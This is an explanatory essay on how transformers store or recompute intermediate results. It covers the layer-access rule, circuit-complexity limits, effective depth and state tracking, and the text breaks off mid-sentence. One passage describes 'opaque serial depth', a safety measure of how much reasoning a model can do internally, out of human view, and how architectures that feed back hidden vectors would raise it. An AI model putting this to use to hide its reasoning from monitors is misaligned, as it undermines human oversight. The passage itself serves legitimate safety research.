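# Recurrent computation in transformers: storing and recomputing intermediate results

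## What it means for a transformer to store or recompute a result

Nearly all current large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Each run of the network is called a forward pass. To produce longer text, software picks a token using these probabilities, appends it to the input and runs the network again.

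Many questions depend on an intermediate result, a quantity needed on the way to an answer that is not itself the answer. A very short program is enough to show this:

`a = 3; b = a + 4; c = b * 2; c = ?`

The answer is 14, and the obvious way to get it is to first compute b = 7, a number that appears nowhere in the text. A conventional computer would write 7 into a memory cell and look it up on the next line. A transformer has no such cell, nor any single memory that it overwrites as it moves through the text, yet language models often answer questions of this kind correctly with the first token they produce. The network may compute 7 at the second line and store it there for later use, or it may compute 7 at the end, from the 3 and the 4. It's also possible that the network never represents 7 as a separate quantity. Telling these possibilities apart requires knowing what a layer does and,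 above all, which parts of the network can read which other parts.

### The parts of a layer

The network first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers with hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Each position in the text has its own vector, and every layer adds to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself. At any depth, it is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers so far have added, and each addition remains unless a later layer cancels it.

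A layer has two components, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Only attention moves information between positions. It computes three smaller vectors, a query, a key and a value, from the residual stream at each position. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted sum of the values to the current position. A layer has several attention heads that do this in parallel, each with its own parameters, and their outputs add up. The MLP transforms the vector at each position separately. It often acts as a lookup of learned facts or rules, such as the rule that 3 plus 4 is 7.

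Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write all this as two updates, which in slightly lighter notation are:

$$m_{l,t} = x_{l,t} + \sum_h \mathrm{attn}_{l,h}(x_{l,t};\ x_{l,1}, \dots, x_{l,t})$$

$$x_{l+1,t} = m_{l,t} + \mathrm{MLP}_l(m_{l,t})$$

Here x with indices l and t is the residual stream at position t as it enters layer l, the sum runs over the heads h, and m is the same vector after attention has added its output. Some models, such as the Pythia family, run attention and the MLP in parallel, so the MLP reads x instead of m. In those models, an MLP can't use what attention fetches until the next layer.

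### The access rule

Every vector on the right-hand side of the first equation has the same layer index, so attention in layer n+1 reads the earlier positions as layer n left them. Since the residual stream is a sum, that includes what the layers below n added. Layer n+1 can't read anything that it or a higher layer produced at those positions, even if the network finished processing those tokens long ago.

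*information flow in transformers*, a blog post by the pseudonymous nostalgebraist, restates the rule for programmers. It describes a function that runs once per token. The runs share a series of memory blocks, roughly one per layer, and each block has a cell for every position. A run has to visit the blocks in order, once each. At each block it writes to its own cell, then reads that cell and the cells for all earlier positions. If block 4 comes 20% of the way through the function and block 16 comes 80% of the way through, the data in block 16 can rest on four times as much computation, but a later token reads it with only 20% of its own run left, rather than 80%.

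The first layer at a new token can't use the higher-layer results for earlier tokens, because that would prevent parallel training. This seems wasteful during generation, when those results already exist. But a training text is complete from the start, so the network can compute layer 1 for every position at once, then layer 2 for every position, and so on. If layer 1 at each token depended on the higher layers at the previous token, the network would have to finish each token before starting the next, and training on a text of a thousand tokens would take a thousand runs in sequence. nostalgebraist guesses that this parallelism accounts for most of the advantage of transformers over earlier architectures, and perhaps all of it. The network computes the same function whether it processes tokens in parallel or one at a time, so a model trained in parallel can still generate one token at a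 time.

*Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* (Fan, Lavril and colleagues, 2020) lifts the rule by blending the vectors from all layers of a past token into one memory vector, which every layer of every later token can read. Training then has to go token by token, but the network gets much better at following changing values. On toy programs of 100 statements that set, increment and conditionally change three variables, a standard four-layer transformer reached 33.7% accuracy and the feedback version 99.1%. Doubling the standard model's depth raised its accuracy to only 47.4%. Fan and colleagues attribute the failure to the access rule, because each time a variable changes, its new value can only appear one layer further up, and eventually there is no layer left. These were small models trained on special-purpose data, so the gap shouldn't be assumed to be the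 same size in large language models.

### The contrast with a recurrent network

The older recurrent neural network (RNN) does have a memory that it updates. At each step it combines its previous state with the new input:

$$s_t = f(s_{t-1}, x_t)$$

The network applies the same function f at every step, so after a thousand tokens the state s has gone through f a thousand times. The drawbacks are that step t can't start until step t−1 finishes, even during training, and that everything the network retains has to fit into s.

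Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) point out in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* that if a transformer runs this update inside its layers, the new state has to sit deeper in the stack than the old one, because combining the old state with the new input takes further computation. The state moves deeper with every token until no layers are left, though for some kinds of update, many steps can be compressed into few.

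A model can go wrong well before it runs out of layers. In an example from Mozer and colleagues, Fred takes a day off, pulls out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. Lepori and colleagues found that in Gemma2-9B, the vector at "bank" is ambiguous in the shallow layers and comes to represent a river bank only in the deep ones. If this happens at, say, the sixth layer, the first five layers at all later tokens can use only the ambiguous version. Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended footwear for a river bank, then answered that Fred would very likely find an ATM there. Mozer and colleagues add that newer models make this mistake much less often, so the rule makes such errors more likely but not inevitable.

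*Transformers are Multi-State RNNs* (Oren, Hassid and colleagues, 2024) rewrites a transformer as a recurrent neural network (RNN) whose state at each layer is a table of keys and values, with one row per token. Each step adds a row, whereas an ordinary RNN is the special case with a single row. The paper also tests capping the table, in models of around 7 billion parameters, by dropping whichever row received the least attention. With an eighth of the full 4,096 rows, the models predicted the text of books almost as well as before (within 0.4 points of perplexity, a measure of prediction error), but they needed about half the rows to find specific details in long documents.

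This is correct as bookkeeping and useful for thinking about how much a model retains, but it blurs a difference that matters a lot for the three-line program. An RNN computes its new state from its old state, whereas a transformer computes a new row at a given layer from the current token's residual stream, which has so far drawn only on rows in lower layers. The transformer never changes old rows, so the table is a growing record. If a later line set b to a new value, the row for the first value would remain unchanged, and some later computation would have to pick the right row.

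### The program, worked by three routes

Attention looks only backwards, so b can't be computed before the token "4" on the second line, which is the number to be added. Suppose that a head in layer 3 copies the 3 from the first line to the "4", and that the MLP in layer 5 turns the 3, the plus sign and the 4 into a 7. From layer 6 on, any later position can fetch that 7 by attending to the "4". A head in layer 8 does so at the "2" on the third line, the MLP in the same layer doubles it, and a head in a higher layer copies the 14 to the last token. The layer numbers are invented, but each step must happen in a higher layer than the step it depends on, except that an MLP can use the output of attention in its own layer.

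The 7 on this route is a stored result, meaning an intermediate result that the network computes at one place and that later computation causally uses from there. If the network computes 7 on the second line but no later computation uses it, the 7 is present but is not a stored result.

On the second route, the heads at the final token fetch the 3, the 4 and the 2 from the input, along with the operations that join them, and use nothing computed at the second line. The MLPs at the final position then work out 7 in one layer and 14 in a later one. This is recomputation, which means deriving an intermediate result again from the input where it is needed, without using an earlier copy. The network doesn't have to pass results from line to line, and the numbers and operations are available from the first layer because they are tokens in the text. But the heads have to find the right tokens without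 using results from the lines in between, which is easy when every program has the same layout and harder when irrelevant assignments sit among the relevant ones. If a second question needed b again, the network would also have to repeat the addition.

In a distributed route, the model computes the answer as a sum of partial contributions, and no single site holds the intermediate result. In the example, (3 + 4) × 2 also equals 6 + 8. One head could add a contribution for the doubled 3 to the residual stream, and another could add one for the doubled 4. The final layers would then turn the sum of these contributions into 14, without 7 being represented anywhere. Real models may not split a sum this neatly, and they can mix routes within a single answer.

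### Caching and recomputation in software

The words "store" and "recompute" also turn up in descriptions of the software that runs these models, where they mean something else.

During generation, the software usually saves the keys and values of every layer for every past token, so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for each new one. This KV cache only avoids repeating identical arithmetic. It doesn't determine whether a network stores or recomputes an intermediate result. Without the cache, a network that stores the result still works out 7 at the second line, repeating the calculation for each new token, and the last token still reads it from there. With the cache, a network that recomputes the result uses the saved entry for the "4" only to retrieve a 4.

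*The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared generation with and without the cache in six models of 135 million to 4 billion parameters. Keys and values are fixed functions of the residual stream, so removing the cache should not change the output, and it did not over 30 generated tokens. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (Chodavarapu and Xu, 2026) found that rounding can make the outputs differ. Three models answered school maths problems in up to 128 tokens, using 16-bit arithmetic, and the texts with and without the cache diverged in every case. At low precision (x + y) + z can differ slightly from x + (y + z), and the two modes add numbers in different orders. Occasionally the difference changes which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. In 32-bit arithmetic the tokens matched. The longer outputs gave rounding more chances to change a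 token, which may partly explain why the two tests had different results. Rounding differences do not affect which route a model takes to b.

Activation recomputation, also known as gradient checkpointing, saves memory during training. Training uses the numbers from the forward pass a second time, to work out how to adjust the weights. Engineers can discard most of those numbers and compute them again when needed. This is even further from the recomputation this section describes, because it has nothing to do with how the model solves a problem.

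### First evidence on which route models take

Researchers mostly use two tools to find out whether a model stores or recomputes a result. One is a probe, a simple classifier that they train to read a quantity from the model's activations. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) used arithmetic puzzles much like the three-line program and trained a separate probe for each variable, token position and layer. Each probe picks the digit with the highest score in Wh + b, where h is the activation vector and W and b are learned weights. High accuracy shows that the value can be read from the activations at that position and layer, but not that the model uses it there.

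Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from a run on another input, to see whether the output changes accordingly. For example, we can run the program with a = 5 and copy the state at the "4" on the second line into the original run. The answer should change from 14 to 18 if the model reads b from that line, or stay at 14 if the model recomputes b at the final token from the 3 and the 4.

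Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, used patching on a 12-layer transformer that they had trained from scratch on 17-line programs. A typical chain is b = 8, q = b, z = q, followed by a query for z, so the task requires only copying. In most programs the value moved along the chain, and patching had an effect at the right-hand side of each successive line. Heads in layers 6 and 7 handled the first link, heads in layers 7 to 9 handled the next two, and heads in layer 11 moved the value to the final token. This is the stored route, with each step in a later layer as the access rule requires. However, when the number was on the first line, the model mostly sent it directly to the end in layer 1, using a shortcut it had learned earlier in training. In the longest chains, patching could not trace the value past the second link.

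A pretrained language model doing actual arithmetic behaves differently. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Merin (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B problems of the form "a = 1 + b, b = 2 + 3; a = ?" and had it answer without written steps. Pairs of problems differed in the first number of b's equation. Patching the state at the end of that equation, where a stored b would sit, produced the answer expected from the changed b in only 6 to 7% of pairs. Patching the changed number's own token did so in 90% or more, and that token continued to affect the answer until about layer 23 of 28. So the model uses the original numbers late and makes little use of a b computed along the way. This fits recomputation at the end, but as Merin notes, it also fits a memorised table that maps the three numbers directly to the answer without computing b.

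The same model readily stores an intermediate result when the question is about facts. To name the capital of the country a city is in, it first has to identify the country. When Merin replaced the hidden state at the city's name at layers 4 to 12 with that of a city in another country, the answer switched to the other country's capital in 82 to 84% of prompts. The country could also be read from the hidden state at the prompt's last token, with at least 92% accuracy from layer 12 on, but replacing the state there did not change the answer through layer 20.

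## How many sequential steps fit in one forward pass

The three-line program needs two sequential calculations. A longer program might change b a hundred times, but the network would still have the same number of layers to process it.

Suppose that each new state depends on the last state and a new token, $s_t = f(s_{t-1}, x_t)$, and that the network works through the chain in order, with at most one update per layer. Let d(t) be the lowest layer after which $s_t$ exists at any position. A layer can only read what lower layers left behind, so the layer that computes $s_t$ must sit above the layer that computed $s_{t-1}$. If the starting state is in the input, so that d(0) = 0, then:

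$$d(t) \ge d(t-1) + 1, \quad \text{so} \quad d(n) \ge n$$

A model with L layers can therefore take at most L steps, or L/k steps if each step needs k layers. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, so it couldn't reach the hundredth change to b this way, even if its layers did nothing else. Real models probably run out of layers much sooner. The small transformer that Wu and colleagues trained used half of its 12 layers to copy a value along three links.

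Each update moves the state up one level, the upward climb that Mozer and colleagues describe. A longer text adds positions, which give the network more capacity at each level but don't add levels. Running the same layers several times adds levels, but Mozer and colleagues point out that the state still moves upward and the number of levels is still finite.

This assumes that the network computes each state from the one before, which isn't necessary when the final state can be written as a formula over the original inputs. A running total, for example, is a sum, so the network can add all the numbers at once. Identifying which chains have no such shortcut is harder, and researchers have mostly approached that question through circuit complexity.

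### What a fixed number of layers can compute

In complexity theory, a circuit is a network of simple gates operating on bits, with no loops. Its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to an output. A threshold gate takes any number of bits and tests either whether at least k of them are 1 or whether at most k are. AND, OR and NOT are special cases. The class TC0 contains the problems that threshold circuits can solve with the same depth for every input length and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of that length.

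A transformer resembles a constant-depth circuit, since it has a fixed number of layers and each one handles every token in parallel. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that such a network can't solve any problem outside TC0, assuming that every number inside it has O(log n) bits for an input of n tokens and that its MLPs can be computed with little memory. O(log n) bits are enough to point to any position in the text but not to pack the whole text into one vector. The proof uses the "uniform" version of TC0, in which one simple procedure can write out the circuit for any input length. Without that condition, the class would include problems that no computer can solve.

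Some earlier papers proved that transformers can compute anything a computer can, but they assumed unlimited precision. Merrill and Sabharwal suspect that any architecture as parallel as the transformer has a limit like the one they proved for transformers. If they are right, the parallelism that makes training fast also limits how many sequential steps the model can compute in one forward pass.

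The bound applies only to exact solutions on sufficiently long inputs, and it doesn't specify how long, so a real model may have no trouble with the lengths that people care about. It also covers only a single forward pass, and stops applying once the model can read its own written steps. To show that a particular problem is out of reach, we also need to know that it lies outside TC0, which usually rests on conjectures. For example, solving a system of linear equations is out of reach if TC0 is smaller than P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Complexity theorists generally believe that TC0 is smaller, but nobody has proved it.

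*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) proves a limit without relying on the conjectures, for one problem that is very similar to the staircase. The task is to apply L functions in sequence to an input of n tokens. A transformer with L layers, in which tokens read only earlier tokens, can do this only if the size of its vectors grows as some power of n. One more layer makes the task exponentially easier. The paper also gives a task that is hard for these models but that an encoder, a transformer in which tokens can read both earlier and later tokens, can solve with exponentially fewer layers.

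### When depth grows with the logarithm of the length

*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that transformers can solve two important problems, recognising regular languages and deciding graph connectivity, if the number of layers grows very slowly with input length. A regular language is a set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise by reading one symbol at a time. Recognising one therefore means following a chain of updates to a state s that has only finitely many possible values.

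The network can combine the updates before applying them. Each token defines a rule that gives the new state for every possible old state. Two neighbouring rules can be merged into one that covers both tokens. Because the number of states is fixed, the merged rule is a small table that fits in a vector. In the next round, the network merges the merged rules. Each round doubles the number of tokens a rule covers, so 1,024 tokens take 10 rounds rather than 1,024 steps. Each round uses the previous round's results and so must run in a later layer, but the number of layers needed grows only with the logarithm of the sequence length.

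Merrill and Sabharwal's construction does this in $4\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 5$ layers for a string of n tokens. That allows strings of up to 64 tokens with 32 layers and up to 262,144 with 80. (The paper's introduction gives 107 and 440,000 because it doesn't round up the logarithm.) A version that repeats the same block of layers needs eight more layers each time n doubles, instead of four.

Graph connectivity is the problem of deciding whether a path leads from one point to another in a network of links. A simple case is following the assignments z = q, q = b, b = 8 from z back to the number. The construction again works by doubling the length of the paths it can detect. If a path of at most four links leads from i to k, and another from k to j, then a path of at most eight links leads from i to j. Each doubling takes two layers, and the total for n points is $18 + 2\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$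 layers, so 32 layers are enough for 128 points.

But the network needs a lot of scratch space to check every possible midpoint k in parallel. The proof supplies n³ blank tokens, over two million for 128 points, and uses some attention heads that can read later tokens. Ordinary language models don't work under these conditions. The proof shows that depth needn't be the obstacle, but it doesn't explain how a real model follows a chain.

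Mozer and colleagues describe log n layers as both sufficient and necessary for these problems, but the case for necessity is weaker. If the usual conjectures hold, no fixed number of layers can handle graph connectivity or the harder regular languages at every input length. In principle, a depth that grows more slowly than log n could still be enough.

These are also results about what someone could build by choosing the weights by hand. Training might never find those weights. To check, Merrill and Sabharwal trained small transformers on a hard regular language, in which every token is a rearrangement of five objects and the model has to output the combined rearrangement so far. They trained on 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 tokens and recorded the longest stretch over which each model stayed at least 95% accurate. For the best run at each depth, the results fitted this line closely:

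$$\text{layers} = 4.8 \log_2 n - 15.8$$

Adding about five layers doubled the length a model could handle, which is close to the four layers per doubling in the construction. Extra width helped far less. In six-layer models, doubling the vector size added only about seven tokens to that length.

By this fit, a 24-layer model can handle sequences of about 310 tokens. With one update per layer it could handle only 24, so these models must have learned some way of combining updates. However, they were trained only on this task, and training on general text puts much less pressure on a language model to learn the same method. The fit also uses the best run at each depth, so it shows what training can achieve rather than what it usually achieves.

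### Counting elementary operations

The theory measures sequential steps in layers, but layers differ between architectures, and it isn't always obvious what should count as one. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) propose a finer unit in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They are interested in this for safety reasons, because a model that can do only limited sequential work internally has to write out longer reasoning, where people can read it.

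They treat the network as a circuit whose gates do very simple things. A gate can combine two numbers, for instance by adding them, multiplying them or taking the larger one, or it can apply a function to a single number. The depth of a network with weights θ is then:

$$\mathrm{Depth}(f_\theta) = \min_{C} \ \max_{P \text{ in } C} \ \mathrm{length}(P)$$

Here C is any circuit that computes the same function as the network, and P is a path through it from input to output. The size of C may grow only polynomially with the number of parameters, which rules out a table listing the answer to every possible input. Opaque serial depth is the largest serial depth between points that people can interpret. If we count every token as interpretable, the opaque serial depth of an ordinary transformer is the serial depth of a single forward pass.

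Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate the depth of a small MLP with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons and one output. Each neuron in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, for a depth of 2. Each neuron in the second does four multiplications in parallel, adds the products in pairs over two rounds and applies ReLU, for a depth of 4. The output neuron does the same without the ReLU, for a depth of 3, which brings the total to 9.

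The same method gives these upper bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models, where T is the number of tokens in the context:

| Model | Depth formula | Depth at maximum length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

Most of the smallest model's depth of 4,490 comes from pairwise additions inside attention and the MLPs, where adding up a thousand numbers counts as 10 steps, so the figure is not a count of reasoning steps. Looking up that 3 plus 4 is 7 may take an entire MLP, which is dozens of these operations in sequence. The figures are upper bounds, because nobody knows how to find the shallowest equivalent circuit. An automatic calculator that Brown-Cohen and colleagues released gives values about 28% higher than their hand calculations because it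 misses some ways of flattening the circuit.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has turned the idea into a measure that companies could report before they train a model. The measure uses circuits of at most 10²⁶ gates, where each gate can be any function from two 32-bit values to one. Its test for which points count as interpretable is also more specific, and Redwood describes it as fairly permissive. These points have to output tokens whose meanings come from pretraining on human-readable material, and developers can't add new tokens without such meanings or use the tokens to encode some other kind of data. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't affect the count, even if it makes the written reasoning hard to follow.

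For a standard transformer, Redwood gives a rule of thumb:

$$\text{depth} \approx \text{layers} \times (4\lceil \log_2 D \rceil + \lceil \log_2 T \rceil + 17)$$

D is the number of entries in each vector. In a model with 32 layers, D = 4,096 and a context of 131,072 tokens, each layer contributes about 82 sequential elementary operations, for a total of about 2,624.

According to Redwood, no open-source model that reasons in natural language exceeds a depth of 17,000, and Redwood would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has an unusually high depth for its number of layers because it uses long sequences of operations that each take very little compute. Redwood considers this a flaw in the definition. The measure is more useful for spotting a change of architecture, such as feeding internal vectors back into the model without turning them into text,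 which multiplies the depth by the number of passes.

### Results that arrive too late

Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun (2024) found in *Racing Thoughts* that Gemma 2 9B settles the meaning of "bank" only in its deep layers. They compare the problem to a race condition, a software bug in which two processes run in parallel and the result is wrong if they finish in the wrong order. In the model, one process works out what "bank" means from the earlier text, while another carries information from "bank" to the question. If the question tokens read "bank" before its meaning is worked out, they pick up the ambiguous version.

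A typical prompt mentions a fishing rod, then a bank, and asks whether the bank is a geographical feature. A paired prompt asks whether it is a financial institution. The model has to answer both correctly, so guessing would succeed a quarter of the time. The model did almost perfectly on the plain prompts, but its accuracy fell sharply when Lepori and colleagues added up to five irrelevant sentences. The same happened with prompts that renamed a country's capital or implied the gender of someone in a given profession.

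Several measurements put the deadline near the middle of the network. Later tokens attended most to "bank" in the middle layers, and the final answer became readable at the last token around layer 20. Blocking attention to the sentence about the fishing rod hurt accuracy when done in the early layers but made no difference in the upper half. Irrelevant sentences made the vector at "bank" take on the right meaning later.

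To test whether the timing caused the errors, Lepori and colleagues took the vector at "bank" from a later layer and inserted it at an earlier one in the same prompt. Accuracy rose, and it rose by a similar amount when they held the vector fixed until it reached its original layer, so that no layer processed it twice. This suggests that the gain didn't come from extra processing, and that the model had computed the right meaning but too late. They counted a success if any pair of layers worked, which inflates the measured gain, although adding random noise with a similar search helped far less. Timing can't explain every error, because in some failures "bank" never acquired the right meaning at any layer.

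### Whether models use the depth they have

Even if many steps fit in principle, a model may leave much of its depth unused. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, studied this mainly in the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B, on ten school maths problems. They found that the size of each layer's contribution relative to the residual stream dropped sharply around the middle of the network. They also skipped one layer at a time and measured how much this changed the later layers' computation. Skipping a layer in the upper half still affected the prediction for the current token but had almost no effect on the computation at later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top.

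This suggests that the upper half of the layers mostly adjusts the probabilities of the next token and rarely produces results for later tokens to read. The access rule gives a reason to expect this, because later tokens could read such results only when they had few layers left. If other models behave the same way, a chain across several tokens can use about half of the layers.

Csordás and colleagues then looked for signs that models use more layers on harder problems. They computed a depth score, the average layer number weighted by how much each layer affects later tokens, for maths problems and multi-hop factual questions. The score didn't increase with the difficulty of the problem or the number of hops, though they had only 20 examples per level. They also trained linear maps to predict the activations of Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48 layers, from those of the 28-layer 1.5B model. The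 best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, such as halfway up both networks. So the larger model seems to spread similar work over more layers, rather than using the extra layers for something new.

The drop in contributions is the weakest part of this evidence. Every layer normalises its input to a standard size, so its output stays fairly small while the residual stream keeps growing. *Write Back the Δ* (2026) cites research that attributes part of the apparent redundancy to this, and warns that a small contribution can still be useful. The skipping experiments are more convincing because they measure effects directly.

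Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended the analysis to Qwen 2.5 models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The share of layers contributing substantially stayed roughly the same across model sizes, and across tasks from everyday text to competition maths. Models trained to write long chains of thought didn't use a larger share either. But the share depends heavily on how it is measured. For the 64-layer base model on school maths, the cutoff after which layers contribute less was layer 46 when defined as the point where layers switch from overwriting the residual stream to reinforcing it, and layer 59 when defined as the point where the most likely next tokens begin to match the final ones. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable. In the smallest chain-of-thought model, one measure put the cutoff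 at layer 1 for school maths and at layers 20 and 24 for the other two tasks.

Both papers also average over all the tokens in an answer, many of which may be easy to predict even when the problem is hard. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using questions with one-token answers. Each prompt describes a chain of 2 to 10 family relations and ends just before the word for how two of the people are related, such as "grandson". Curth and colleagues read the model's best guess at every layer with the logit lens, which applies the network's final output step early.

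In most of the smaller models, the right answer began to emerge at the same layer for short and long chains, and accuracy was poor throughout. In some of the larger ones, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, it emerged several layers earlier for short chains. Similarly, patching showed that models generally began moving information between tokens at lower layers when chains were longer, so the computation spanned more layers. Curth and colleagues rightly call this limited evidence, but it counts against the idea that models use the same depth for everything.

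Training on the task made the effect clearer. When Curth and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on the family stories without trying to preserve their general language ability, the models used more layers for longer chains and reached plausible answers earlier for short ones. Csordás and colleagues had seen something similar in small models trained from scratch on maths, which used deeper layers for later steps of a calculation. Fine-tuning a pretrained Llama model mostly failed to produce this pattern, so the way a model uses its layers may be hard to change after it has been trained on general text.

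## Recomputing a changing state from the whole input in parallel

A model can output the latest state of something without having tracked every change to it. The easiest case is a variable that a program keeps overwriting. After `b = 3; b = 9; b = 4`, an attention head can retrieve 4 by finding the most recent assignment to `b` and ignoring the earlier ones.

Parity is harder because every change affects the answer. Suppose a state starts at 0 and flips at every 1 in the input. On the bits 10110100, a program that reads from left to right passes through the states 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, ending at 0. A program can get the same answer by combining bits in pairs, writing 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they match. The pairs 10, 11, 01 and 00 give 1, 0, 1, 0. Pairing those results gives 1, 1, and the last pair gives 0. That takes three rounds rather than eight steps, and a million bits would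 take 20 rounds.

In a transformer, each round needs a higher layer. In the first round, the last position combines its own bit with the bit before it. In the second, it reads the position two back, which by then covers bits 5 and 6, and in the third it reads the position four back, which covers bits 1 to 4. Every other position does the same in parallel, so each gets its own answer. The last position does read some results that earlier positions computed and stored, but these results describe stretches of the input, and the network never uses the state after bit 7 to compute the state after bit 8.

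Parity also has an even shallower solution, which needs only one layer and uses only the input. An attention head that weights all bits equally computes the average of the bits, here 0.5. Multiplying this by the length gives the number of 1s, here four, and an MLP that has learned the parity of each count outputs 0.

A recurrent network learns something closer to a memory cell. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) found that a recurrent network trained on parity learns to merge its hidden states for equivalent histories, such as 11 and 00. It found no clear merging in a transformer's hidden states, although the attention weights showed a similar pattern.

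### Composing updates before applying them

Working in pairs is possible because the grouping doesn't affect the result, a property called associativity. It holds for any sequence of updates, as long as the network combines the updates themselves and keeps them in order. Suppose that each line of a program multiplies b by one number and adds another. Two such lines in a row merge into one:

$$x \mapsto a_1x + c_1 \ \text{ then } \ x \mapsto a_2x + c_2 \quad = \quad x \mapsto (a_2a_1)x + (a_2c_1 + c_2)$$

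The merged update is still two numbers, so a network can merge the lines in rounds, as in Merrill and Sabharwal's construction for regular languages. An associative scan is an algorithm that does this for every position at once.

The method saves time only if merged updates stay compact. If every line replaced b with b² + 1, merging ten lines would give a polynomial of degree 1,024, and writing it out would take far more space than the ten lines. Merged updates do stay compact when the state has only a few possible values, because each one is then a small table.

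*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) studies semiautomata, which consist of a finite set Q of states, a set of possible inputs and a rule for updating the state. A network is a shortcut if it outputs the correct states for T inputs with a depth that grows more slowly than T. The main theorem is that every semiautomaton has a transformer shortcut of depth O(log T), with vectors of size O(|Q|) and MLPs of width O(|Q|²). The proof merges updates in a tree. The theorem allows a different network for each T, so a network built for 100 inputs may not work on 200.

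Many semiautomata need even less depth. Krohn and Rhodes proved in 1965 that any semiautomaton can be broken down into simple parts, a bit like factorising an integer. In the solvable ones, the only parts are counters that wrap around, such as parity, and memory cells that inputs can overwrite. One transformer layer can handle either kind, with attention spread evenly to count or focused sharply to find the latest write. Liu and colleagues prove that a depth of O(|Q|² log |Q|) is enough for any solvable semiautomaton, however long the input. But the width can grow exponentially with the number of states, and the MLPs must also grow with T because they store the remainder for every possible count.

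Some tasks need even less depth. Suppose a marker moves left or right along a line of n cells and stays put when a move would take it past either end. Two layers are enough to track its position for any n and any T. The construction relies on detecting when the marker was last at either end. In models trained on this task, Liu and colleagues found heads that attend to those moments, consistent with the proof, but they didn't try to explain the trained networks in full.

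### What training finds, and where it breaks

To test whether training finds shortcuts, Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models with 1 to 16 layers on 19 semiautomata, using sequences of 100 inputs. They trained each model on at most a million sequences, far too few to memorise the task. For every semiautomaton, at least one model exceeded 99% accuracy on new sequences of the same kind. These figures are for the best of 20 runs, and training was unstable, with accuracy sometimes falling partway through, so the experiment shows that training can find shortcuts but not that it usually does.

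The models were much less reliable on other kinds of input. During training on parity, each bit was equally likely to be 0 or 1, so nearly all sequences of 100 bits contained between 35 and 65 ones. Accuracy fell as the share of ones moved away from a half, and the errors were concentrated on counts that were rare in training. We'd expect this pattern from a model that counts the ones and then looks up whether the count is even, but not from one that combines the bits in a tree of pairs.

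Accuracy also dropped sharply on sequences longer than those in training, partly because the models had not been trained on the later positions. Randomly shifting the positions during training only partly fixed the problem. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, stayed at 100% in all these tests. It also did better than the transformers when the training data left out many of the intermediate states. Liu and colleagues could make transformers equally robust by having them write out each state and attend mainly to recent tokens, but the transformers were then effectively no longer using the shortcut.

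A transformer may fail to learn even the one-layer solution during training. In *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026), a 16-layer GPT scored 49.4% on the parity of 256 bits after 2,000 training steps, no better than guessing, while two models with added recurrence scored 99% and 100%. This was a single run with little training, so it is better evidence of how easily the models learn parity than of what they can compute.

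### Looking for the algorithm inside the model

High accuracy doesn't show which method a model uses. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, looked for the method directly. They used the rearrangement task that Merrill and Sabharwal trained their models on, but with either three or five objects. Each token stands for a permutation, such as 42315, which moves the first object to fourth place, and the model has to output the current order after each token. Three objects have 6 possible orders and five have 120. For each task, Li and colleagues generated one million different sequences of 100 permutations, set aside a tenth for analysis and trained on the rest for 20 passes. Most experiments started from Pythia-160M, a 12-layer language model pretrained on general text.

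They considered four algorithms that such a model might learn:

- The sequential algorithm applies one more permutation in each layer. With 12 layers, it would get only about 12 tokens into the sequence.
- The parallel algorithm computes every state within a fixed number of layers. This is possible for three objects but probably not for five.
- The associative algorithm merges neighbouring stretches of permutations, like the tree for parity.
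- The parity-associative algorithm starts with a partial answer. A permutation is even or odd depending on how many swaps it takes to produce it. Adding up these parities gives the parity of the final order and rules out half the possible answers. The model then finds the rest with an associative scan.

If h with indices t and l is what position t holds after layer l, the associative algorithm computes

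$$h_{t,l} = h_{t-2^{l-1},\,l-1} \cdot h_{t,\,l-1}$$

where the dot means applying the left permutation first. Each layer doubles the stretch that a position covers, so 100 permutations take seven layers.

Li and colleagues tested for these algorithms with linear probes, which they trained at each layer to read the state and its parity. They also used a variant of activation patching. They replaced the first permutation of a sequence, which changed the answer. Then, at one layer, they restored the original activations for all tokens up to some position and checked whether the original answer came back. The algorithms predict different results:

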